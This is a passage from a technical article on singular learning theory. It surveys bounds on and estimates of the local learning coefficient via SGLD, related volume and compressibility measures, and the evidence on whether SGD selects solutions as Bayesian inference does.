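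*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for a much wider range of activation functions, including swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. "Three-layer" counts the input and output, so these networks also have one hidden layer. Each hidden unit needed to represent the true function adds the full one half per parameter to the bound. Redundant units add much less, and Kurumadani explains how much by analogy with a shopping problem.

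In the simplest case, with one input and one output, the redundant tanh units produce $\sum_i a_i \tanh(b_i x)$. Expanding this in powers of $x$ gives terms in $x$, $x^3$, $x^5$ and so on, and fitting the data requires each coefficient to be zero. The coefficient of $x^3$ contains the cubes of the small weights $b_i$, so it is already close to zero and adds less to the exponent. In the shopping problem, each term is an item whose price is its power, the budget is the number of redundant input weights, and $\lambda$ is half the number of items one can afford. With 100 redundant units, the budget of 100 buys exactly ten items, since $1 + 3 + \dots + 19 = 100$, so $\lambda = 5$, which matches the exact formula. If the true function needs three more units, with two weights each, the bound rises from 5 to 8 in a network with 206 parameters.

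The bound matches the known exact values for tanh networks with one input. With more inputs, it can be too high. For the two $d \times d$ matrices above, it gives $d^2/2$ instead of the exact $3d^2/8$ because the proof covers only some of the coordinate patches that resolve the singularity. The bound also assumes that the network can represent the true distribution, and it does not extend to networks with more hidden layers.

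Computing the learning coefficient exactly is now routine for models with only two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps is at most quadratic in the polynomial's degree. One proposed use is to calibrate the sampling methods researchers use to estimate $\lambda$ in larger networks such as transformers, where there are no exact values to check the estimates against.

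## Estimating the local learning coefficient in a trained network

Nobody knows how to calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a transformer or an image classifier, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The usual method, from Lau and colleagues, adds random noise to the trained parameters over many small steps and measures how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate.

### How the estimator works

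In principle, one could estimate the local learning coefficient by calculating the free energy of a small region around the trained parameters $w^*$, subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ and dividing by $\log n$, but the free energy is an integral over every parameter, which nobody can compute for a large network. Lau and colleagues avoid this integral by using a result that Watanabe published in 2013 about a tempered posterior, in which a number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, multiplies the loss. When $\beta = 1/\log n$, the average of $nL_n(w)$ over this posterior agrees with the free energy in its leading terms.

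The samples also have to stay near $w^*$. Instead of drawing a hard boundary, Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian term, which makes parameters less likely the further they are from $w^*$:

$$p(w \mid w^*, \beta, \gamma) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average excess loss under this distribution:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{w \mid w^*,\beta,\gamma}\, L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right]$$

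The factor of $n\beta$ comes from the volume law. If we ignore the Gaussian term and the difference between training loss and population loss, and assume $V(\epsilon) = c\,\epsilon^\lambda$, then the probability density of an excess loss $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The average of $\epsilon$ is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy still has a $\log n$ term when the Gaussian term is included, but they only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC for suitable $\gamma$.

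To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Writing $\eta$ for the step size and $m$ for the number of examples in a batch, each step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log p(y_i|x_i,w_t) + \gamma\,(w^* - w_t)\right] + N(0,\eta)$$

The procedure is:

1. Start the chain at $w^*$.
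2. At each step, draw a batch and apply the update. The first term lowers the loss on the batch, the second pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$, and the third adds independent noise of variance $\eta$ to every parameter.
3. Record the loss on the batch, which the gradient calculation has already produced.
4. Wait for the loss to climb from its starting value and level off. Discard the steps before that point, known as the burn-in, and average the rest.
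5. Subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), one estimate for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, took about three and a half hours on a single H200 GPU.

### What the settings do

A quadratic loss shows how the settings affect the result. Suppose that in one direction the loss rises as $hx^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature. In a regular model this direction should add one half to $\lambda$, however small $h$ is. A chain of $T$ steps instead adds about

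$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}\cdot\left(1 - e^{-\eta\,(n\beta h+\gamma)\,T}\right)$$

The first fraction is close to 1 only if $h$ is well above $\gamma/n\beta$. So $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together set a cut-off, and directions flatter than this add almost nothing to the estimate. The last factor depends on the step size and the chain length. If the chain is too short to spread out along the flatter directions, the estimate is too low.

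A larger step size lets the chain spread faster, but numerical errors can inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They suggest checking it with the acceptance probability that a related sampler would use to reject steps with large numerical errors, and they aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. They also recommend a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 for troublesome chains, because a large $\gamma$ can outweigh the gradient, making the samples reflect the Gaussian term instead of the loss.

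The settings vary widely in practice. Urdshals and colleagues found $\beta = 1/\log n$ too small for stable estimates in Pythia, a family of open language models, and set $n\beta$ to 30. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) sets it to 1.77. The table compares these settings with two from Lau and colleagues.

| Network | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Cut-off $\gamma/n\beta$ | Step size | Steps per chain |
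|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 |
| ResNet18 | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 3,000 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 30 | 300 | 10 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 100 |
| Billion-parameter language model | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.06 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 210 |

(The Pythia estimates used a sampler that adapts the step size for each parameter, so its step size is not directly comparable with the others.)

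The definition of $\lambda$ takes the loss tolerance to zero, but in practice a sampling chain explores at some nonzero tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet that the temperature controls the resolution at which the loss landscape is measured. Estimates made with different settings therefore measure the landscape at different resolutions, and there is little reason to expect them to agree.

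### Checks against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true learning coefficient. They generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, ranging from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters, and ran SGLD from a known optimum. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values across the whole range, and still did when SGLD started instead from the parameters reached after 50,000 steps of SGD training.

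The comparison is slightly inexact because the formula gives the global coefficient, while the chains started at randomly chosen optima, where the local coefficient could be higher.

Lau and colleagues also checked that the estimate stays the same when weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. In a small ReLU network, they multiplied one layer's weights by a factor and divided the next layer's by the same factor. The estimate was constant up to sampling error as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, although they had to adjust the sampler by hand to the scale of each layer. In another experiment, they trained a network with 1.86 million parameters on MNIST with either SGD or entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find regions of low free energy. Entropy-SGD should find more degenerate solutions, and its estimates were indeed lower, though the estimates for both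 optimizers were around 1,000.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

The experiment most obviously relevant to generalization used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10. Practitioners have long known that some SGD settings give better test accuracy than others even when all of them fit the training data. Lau and colleagues varied three such settings one at a time: the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, from 0 to 0.9. They ran each configuration with five random seeds and estimated the LLC throughout training, keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison.

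Most runs reached zero training loss, but the networks still differed in their estimated LLC. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Stronger weight decay was also associated with a lower LLC.

This pattern is consistent with degeneracy helping networks generalize, but it is a correlation across optimizer settings, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of degeneracy from that of curvature. SGD with a high learning rate cannot settle where the loss curves sharply, so it tends to end up in flatter regions. The true $\lambda$ does not depend on how sharply the loss curves, but the estimate does. For a quadratic loss and the ResNet18 settings in the table, a direction with curvature 1 adds about 94% of its full contribution of one half by the end of the chain, while a direction with curvature 0.01 adds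 about 3%. A network could therefore get a lower estimate just because its loss curves more gently, without being more degenerate in Watanabe's sense.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the population loss. SGD with a finite dataset rarely stops exactly at one, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually far from one, but developmental interpretability depends on LLC estimates at such checkpoints.

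Sometimes the problem is obvious because the estimate is negative, which is impossible for an exponent that describes a shrinking volume. According to *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a negative estimate means that the chain visited a significant volume of parameters with lower loss than $w^*$, so $w^*$ was not a minimum. Lau and colleagues note, however, that a chain can start at a genuine local minimum and still reach parameters with lower loss. A smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger $\gamma$ can prevent this, but the first two risk exploring too little and the third can outweigh the loss's influence on the chain. In the ResNet18 experiments, they removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand, and report that these were rare.

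A positive estimate doesn't prove that $w^*$ is a minimum. If the loss falls in a few directions and rises in thousands of others, the average excess loss, and therefore the estimate, will still be positive.

One response is to reinterpret the estimate. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the distribution around any parameter on the training path as a "local Bayesian model" and uses that model to study the network. This makes the estimate a well-defined property of the checkpoint and the sampler's target distribution. But the theorems linking $\lambda$ to free energy and test error concern minima, and a well-defined average is not enough to extend them to other points on the path.

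### How good are the samplers?

Even at a true minimum, there is no proof that SGLD samples from the right distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, reviewed the existing convergence theorems and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, typically no faster than linearly. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a version of the sampler without batches can diverge under such conditions. Why SGLD works as well as it does near a minimum is an open problem.

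Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore built a benchmark of deep linear networks, each with an optimal parameter whose exact local coefficient they could calculate. This removes the looseness in the earlier comparison. Some of these parameters, which they call special, are the most degenerate optima of their network, while others, which they call generic, are usually less degenerate. They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two variants, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, that adapt the step size for each weight.

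At special parameters, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less spread, and in the larger networks they also ordered pairs of networks correctly more often. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easier to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns values far above the theoretical maximum of $d/2$, while the Adam version gets worse gradually.

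They also found the same advantage in a four-layer attention-only transformer, where they estimated a refined LLC restricted to the weights of a single attention head. RMSProp gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. Nobody knows the true values for this model, so the consistency suggests the estimates are stable but doesn't show that they are accurate.

LLC estimates can be compared even if their absolute values are wrong, as long as the error is roughly the same for everything in the comparison. Researchers often defend the estimates by saying they need only comparisons, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing networks that share a context, with all but one factor held constant. However, the benchmark gives some reason to doubt that the error stays the same. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but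 too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The bias may therefore change if training moves a network from a less degenerate region to a more degenerate one. A large, repeatable change in the estimate probably reflects a real change in the loss landscape, but a small one might not.

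Deep linear networks are also an easy case because their coefficient always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, that rule would give 1/2 instead of the correct 1/4, because the loss rises unusually slowly as the parameters move away from the optimal set. The benchmark doesn't include this kind of degeneracy, and nobody knows how much of it a transformer has.

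### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume of the region around a trained network instead of the rate at which that volume shrinks. They start at the trained parameters, pick a random direction, and find how far they can go before the network's predictions change by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume. They weight the volume by the distribution used to initialize the network, which gives the probability that a random initialization would land in that region. For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, this probability is about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

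The method compares predictions with the trained network's own rather than with the correct answers, so the trained parameters are always at the minimum and the method works at any checkpoint. It is also much faster than SGLD. However, volume depends on the radius raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the radius is 1% longer counts about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. A sample of a hundred directions will almost certainly miss the directions that contribute most of the volume, so the estimate is nearly always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using information from the Adam optimizer to sample flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close they get to the true volume.

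Their main test resembles the problem of the two Inception networks. They trained two copies of a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR10, one normally and one with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a held-out set of "poison" images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the other network's for much of training, then dropped below it at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison images diverged.

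This result supports the idea that networks which generalize well occupy more of parameter space, but it gives less support to the learning coefficient. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold, the volume shrank at about the rate expected of a quadratic bowl, with an exponent of half the number of parameters. They suggest this is either because they used KL divergence instead of the training loss or because the Gaussian weighting cuts off the flat directions. If both networks have the same exponent, the difference in their volumes must come from the constant $c$ of the volume law, which $\lambda$ does not include.

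### Compressibility in Pythia

If many nearby parameters do almost equally well, one should be able to store the parameters imprecisely without losing much. Urdshals and colleagues make this exact for an idealized code, in which a sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode $n$ examples. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the shortest possible length by $\lambda\log n$, to leading order. For practical compression they give a rougher argument. Rounding each of $d$ weights to a grid confines the parameters to a small cell, and if the cell's volume has to be no larger than $V(\epsilon)$, the number of bits needed per weight is about

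$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

They tested the idea on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. At each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values at that point with the estimated LLC. In each model, the relationship was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints, with $R^2$ of 0.98 or more after they excluded some checkpoints from the fits. A second compression method, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, gave a similar but less regular trend that flattened late in training in the largest model.

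Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check on LLC estimates in large models. It is some evidence, but weaker than the $R^2$ suggests, because both quantities rise during training and any two quantities that grow steadily over a run would correlate well. The critical number of values gives a similar curve when plotted against the training step instead of the LLC. The straight line also isn't quite the predicted relationship, since the formula makes the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, proportional to $\lambda$.

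The absolute values fit badly, because the estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues list this among the serious problems with current practice. An LLC of 500 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model would imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at their loss tolerance, when even a choice between two values takes one bit. The cut-off of 10 in the settings table may partly explain the low estimates, because it would remove most of the flatter directions from the count. A more demanding test would compare networks at the same point in training whose LLCs differ for another reason, such as the ResNet18 networks trained at different learning rates, and check whether those with lower LLCs compress further.

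## Whether gradient descent chooses as Bayesian inference does

The free energy formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows. In practice, people train large networks with SGD, usually on a dataset of fixed size, and the parameters change as the number of steps grows. If SGD selects solutions differently from the posterior, $\lambda$ cannot explain why training produced one circuit and not another, and $\lambda/n$ describes a Bayesian learner rather than the trained network.

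### Samples and steps

Each dataset has one posterior, spread over the whole parameter space. As more examples arrive, most of the probability can move from one solution to a distant one without passing through the parameters in between. An SGD run has a single parameter setting at a time and can only reach a new solution by small steps through those parameters. In most experiments, the number of examples $n$ also stays fixed throughout training, so the posterior does not change even when the loss suddenly drops.

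Language-model pretraining is somewhat closer to the Bayesian picture, since most batches contain new text, so the number of examples grows with the number of steps. Even so, Murfet told Filan that no rigorous argument yet justifies the prediction that SGD passes through the same stages as the posterior, although the prediction can be checked.

One way to connect SGD to Bayesian inference is to treat it as a sampler. Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, so SGD behaves like gradient descent with added noise, much as SGLD does. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a tempered posterior if this noise had the same covariance everywhere and were equally strong in every direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a similar derivation, in which the temperature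 rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats SGD with a constant learning rate as a process that moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and explains how to tune SGD so that the fluctuations approximate the posterior.

On this account, the temperature of SGD corresponds to the sample size in Bayesian inference. Taking more steps brings SGD closer to its long-run distribution but does not change that distribution. Imitating a growing dataset would require lowering the temperature during training, for instance by reducing the learning rate.

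The condition on the noise also fails in very simple singular models. Take $y = (u+v)x$ again, with squared error. On every example, the gradients with respect to $u$ and $v$ are equal, so SGD always changes both by the same amount and $u - v$ never changes. SGLD adds separate noise to $u$ and $v$, so it can move along the line where $u+v$ is constant. The difference doesn't matter here, because every point on the line gives the same predictions. But it means that SGD may have no noise in the directions that make a model singular.

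*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian inference is smaller than it looks, because Khan and Rue have derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But their result is about the form of an update and doesn't show which of two distant solutions a training run will reach.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that Watanabe's theory concerns the singularities of the population loss in the limit of many examples, while SGD follows the training loss on one fixed sample. When a network has more parameters than examples, moving between parameter settings that fit the sample exactly keeps the training loss at zero but can change the network's predictions on other inputs.

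### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues studied both processes in one network, the small autoencoder whose posterior switches from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. The network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

where $W$ has two rows and six columns and $b$ has six entries, making 18 parameters. Each input has one nonzero feature, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The columns of $W$ are the six vectors in the plane that form the polygons.

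Besides the pentagon and hexagon, there are many versions of the square, which represents at most four features. In some, a large negative bias switches off one or more corners. For a feature it leaves out, the network can either output zero or use a positive bias to output the feature's average value, 1/12, whatever the input. Outputting the average gives a slightly lower loss. The table compares four solutions. Its last column gives half the squared norm of the parameters, which the Gaussian prior in these experiments adds to the free energy.

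| Solution | Loss | $\lambda$ | Prior cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one missing feature at its average | 0.1042 | about 5 (estimated) | 2.00 |
| Pentagon, missing feature at zero | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon, missing feature at its average | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The prior term matters at these sample sizes. The predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon comes at $n = 601$ when the term is included, but at about $n = 445$ when only loss and $\lambda$ are used.

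For SGD, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and trained with batches of 20 for 4,500 passes through the data. They started these runs near a square so that training would pass through high-loss solutions early on. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at $n = 100$. In both experiments, the loss tended to plateau at the values of the known polygons. The estimated LLC rose when the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, though for the most degenerate squares the estimates were negative and only their order was informative.

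The same polygons appear in both processes, as expected. They are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, so SGD slows down near them. The posterior concentrates around them because they are the best solutions in their part of the space.

The transitions in training match those in the posterior less well. Chen and colleagues list eight seen in training, most of them between versions of the square. The longest sequence ran from a square with one corner switched off to the square in the table, then to the pentagon, then to the pentagon that outputs the average of its missing feature. They never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon, which is the main transition in the posterior. By the free energy formula, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at $n = 1{,}000$, so the runs had enough data for a Bayesian learner to make the change.

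Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that when SGD moves from solution A to solution B, there is some sample size at which the posterior's preference also switches from A to B. The reverse need not hold, because A and B may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. Since SGD transitions lower the loss, the hypothesis mainly requires $\lambda$ to rise. If we ignore the constant terms, the switch happens where

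$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}{L_A - L_B}$$

and this has a solution only if the right-hand side is positive. Chen and colleagues found a predicted switch for six of the eight transitions. The other two would occur at such small $n$ that a slight change in the constants or in the estimated $\lambda$ could remove them.

Six out of eight is weaker support for the hypothesis than it sounds, because a transition can count as having an antecedent even when both solutions have almost no posterior mass. In the last step of the longest sequence, the second pentagon overtakes the first at about 1,600 examples, according to the formula, so this transition has an antecedent. But by then the hexagon has over a hundred million times the posterior mass of either pentagon, and the second pentagon does not hold most of the posterior at any sample size.

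The falling loss and rising $\lambda$ can also be explained without a posterior. In deep linear networks, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to pass close to a series of saddle points, fitting a low-rank approximation first and then adding one rank at a time. Each saddle is more complex than the last, so $\lambda$ rises as the loss falls. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) considers this picture most applicable early in training and in simple settings, and expects it to become mixed with noisy, high-dimensional effects in larger networks.

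The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes an agent that first moves up or left at random, wherever its goal is, and by the end of training heads straight for the goal. The estimated LLC rose rapidly at each transition, and its value in the first phase was consistent across 25 random seeds. This makes it more likely that SGD generally moves from degenerate solutions to less degenerate ones, but the saddle-point explanation would also predict this.

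### How often SGD finds a function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared where gradient descent and Bayesian inference end up, regardless of the path each takes. Their main experiment used MNIST digits, classified as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They counted two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images. By this definition, $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions fit the training data.

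To find how often SGD reaches each function, they trained a million copies of a network with two hidden layers from different random initializations, stopping each at the first pass with no training errors. For the Bayesian probabilities, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which is the limit of the Bayesian network as its layers become infinitely wide.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. Each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, a small difference given that the average function has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for other architectures, optimizers and datasets, including film reviews.

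The agreement was much worse when they randomized 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images.

| | True labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average test error, Bayesian | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of SGD probability on functions found by both | 97.7% | 24.3% |
| Share of Bayesian probability on functions found by both | 99.96% | 99.3% |

With noisy labels, the optimizer still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favours, but most of its runs ended at other functions. Mingard and colleagues have an explanation that fits both sets of results. SGD starts from random parameters, so it is likely to reach a function that occupies an enormous region of parameter space before it finds one that occupies a tiny region. The details of its path hardly matter when the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, but they matter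 more with random labels, where the regions differ less. The argument does not require SGD to reach a long-run distribution, so it can apply to these experiments, where training stopped as soon as the network fitted the data.

This is good evidence that much of the tendency to generalize is already present in the way parameters map to functions, before any training with SGD. It is less useful for deciding whether $\lambda$ governs the choice of circuit, for three reasons. First, two networks can give the same labels to 100 images and compute them differently. Second, the Bayesian probabilities measure how much of parameter space a function occupies, whereas $\lambda$ is the rate at which a low-loss region shrinks. Third, the Gaussian process describes the limit of infinite width with the data fixed, whereas Watanabe's theorems apply in the limit of infinite data with the network fixed.

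The optimizer's settings also affected test error. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size brought it down to 2.14%. The posterior does not depend on either setting. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalize at all, but the effects would matter a great deal to someone choosing between two training methods.

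### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) tried to derive SGD's long-run distribution without assuming that minima are quadratic, as an earlier derivation had. They began with how far the parameters travel from their starting point. In ordinary Brownian motion, this distance grows as the square root of time. In the networks they trained, it grew faster than that at first and more slowly later. A particle slows down in the same way in a porous material, where it can only move through the pores, which correspond here to regions of low loss.

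The account uses two dimensions. The LLC describes how much low-loss volume there is near a point. The spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how fast SGD explores that volume, which after $t$ steps has grown to about $t^{d_s/2}$. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives the distance travelled:

$$R(t) \sim t^{\,d_s/2\lambda}$$

Degeneracy slows SGD by trapping it. A region with a low $\lambda$ has a large low-loss volume, and if the noise is equal in all directions and the gradient is close to zero, the time SGD needs to leave the region is proportional to that volume.

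Hennick and De Baerdemacker summarize the motion by a diffusion coefficient $D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}$, where $\xi$ is the length scale over which one averages out small irregularities. Suppose $D$ is roughly constant in some region and SGD settles into a steady state there. With the learning rate set to 1 for simplicity, the steady state is

$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-L_n(w)/D}$$

Raising this to the power $nD$ gives the likelihood, $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. So within the region, SGD's distribution is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on $\lambda$ and $d_s$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering as a correction for accessibility. In their account, SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some places because it cannot reasonably reach others.

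The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, parameters near a critical point and a value of $\lambda$ that hardly varies within the region, so it does not apply across a transition. It also assumes that a steady state exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that in an unbounded space, even a small steady drift in the parameters would eventually prevent a steady state, and they note that label noise could keep the parameters circulating indefinitely.

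The least convincing assumption is that one number can describe the noise in all directions. Their proof shows that the difference between the true noise and equal noise becomes small when the learning rate is low or the batches are large, but this is because the noise as a whole becomes small. The ratio between the noise in steep directions and the noise in flat ones stays the same, and in $y = (u+v)x$ the noise in the flat direction is zero.

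Their first set of tests covered small language models, image classifiers and many MNIST networks. The distance travelled followed a power law closely, with $r^2$ of at least 0.98 in the language and image models, and $d_s$ was always below $\lambda$, as the theory predicts. However, they obtained $d_s$ by fitting the slope of $\log R$ against $\log t$ and multiplying it by $2\lambda$, so checking that $d_s \le \lambda$ only tests whether the slope is at most one half, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For ResNet18, which they had already fine-tuned with Adam, the fitted slope was 0.004, so the distance would grow by only about 3% between step 1 and step 2,000. The MNIST networks gave a more useful result. Among those trained by SGD, $\lambda$ correlated strongly with the distance travelled. It did not among those trained by Adam, which the theory does not cover.

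In the second test, they compared the distributions directly. They trained 500 copies of a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and used SGLD to estimate how much of the posterior lies in each cluster. SGD's most common cluster was not the one with the most posterior mass. After they applied the correction with $\xi = 0.5$, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

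Two features of this test limit what it can establish. First, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by checking which values made the distributions agree, and its value can reverse the effect of the correction. When $\xi$ is above 1, the formula makes diffusion faster where $\lambda$ is low, as they describe, but when $\xi$ is 0.5, it makes diffusion slower there. Second, they started the SGLD chains from solutions that SGD had found, so if most of the posterior's mass is somewhere SGD never goes, the chains would probably miss it too.

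### Initialization, barriers and time

The two-parameter loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ shows how the starting point can override degeneracy. The loss is zero on both axes. At a typical point, $\lambda$ is 1/4 on the axis $w_2 = 0$ and 1/2 on the axis $w_1 = 0$, so the posterior increasingly concentrates near $w_2 = 0$ as $n$ grows. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $2w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant, so it ends on the axis $w_2 = 0$ if this quantity is positive at the start and on the axis $w_1 = 0$ if it is negative.

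If the starting points are uniform over the square between −1 and 1, about 19% of runs end on the second axis with $|w_2|$ above 1/2, regardless of $n$. With a uniform prior on the same square, the posterior has about 5% of its mass where $|w_2|$ is above 1/2 when $n = 10{,}000$, and 0.5% when $n$ is 100 million. Batch noise would not move a run after it reached the axis if every example fit exactly there, because every example's gradient would be zero.

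Weight decay keeps the parameters moving by adding a drift along the set of minima, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* explains. In the example, this drift would carry every run to the origin, where $\lambda$ is 1/4, which would remove the disagreement. But in general the smallest parameters need not be the most degenerate ones. A Gaussian prior has the same form as weight decay, but it affects only the bounded terms of a Bayesian learner's free energy.

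Solutions can also be out of reach because of the barriers between them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes this problem using two limits, infinite time and zero noise, whose order matters. Running a noisy process for infinite time and then letting the noise go to zero gives the solution that is most probable under the posterior. If the noise is removed first, the process can get stuck in a local minimum, however long it runs.

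For Langevin dynamics, the typical time to cross a barrier of height $h$ at temperature $T$ grows like $e^{h/T}$. Sampling the posterior for $n$ examples corresponds to $T = 1/n$, so a barrier of 0.01 multiplies the time by about 22,000 when $n$ is 1,000 and by about $10^{17}$ when $n$ is 4,000. More data concentrate the posterior on the better solution, but they also make it harder for any local process to reach that solution. Chen and colleagues' posterior sampler had this problem. At 1,000 examples its chains moved freely between polygons, but at 4,000 most of them started at a pentagon that outputs the average of its missing feature and rarely left, and only one of those found the hexagon.

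Even without a barrier, SGD may need an impractical number of steps. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) summarizes theorems about learning a function of a few out of $d$ inputs when each step uses a new example. If the function is $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, SGD can learn one input at a time, and the number of steps grows in proportion to $d$. If it is $x_1x_2x_3$, the first two inputs give no signal without the third, and the number of steps grows roughly as $d^2$. Mathematicians have proved rates like the second only in certain settings, and the general rule for ordinary SGD is a conjecture.

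With 1,000 inputs, that is a difference between thousands of steps and millions, ignoring constants. A Bayesian learner usually needs only about 40 examples if each input is 1 or −1 and the learner knows that the answer is a product of three of them. There are about 166 million such products, and each example rules out roughly half of the wrong ones that remain. The number of examples needed to identify a solution can therefore be a poor guide to how long SGD takes to find it, and neither the loss nor $\lambda$ at the final parameters measures that search time.

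## Dividing a training run into stages

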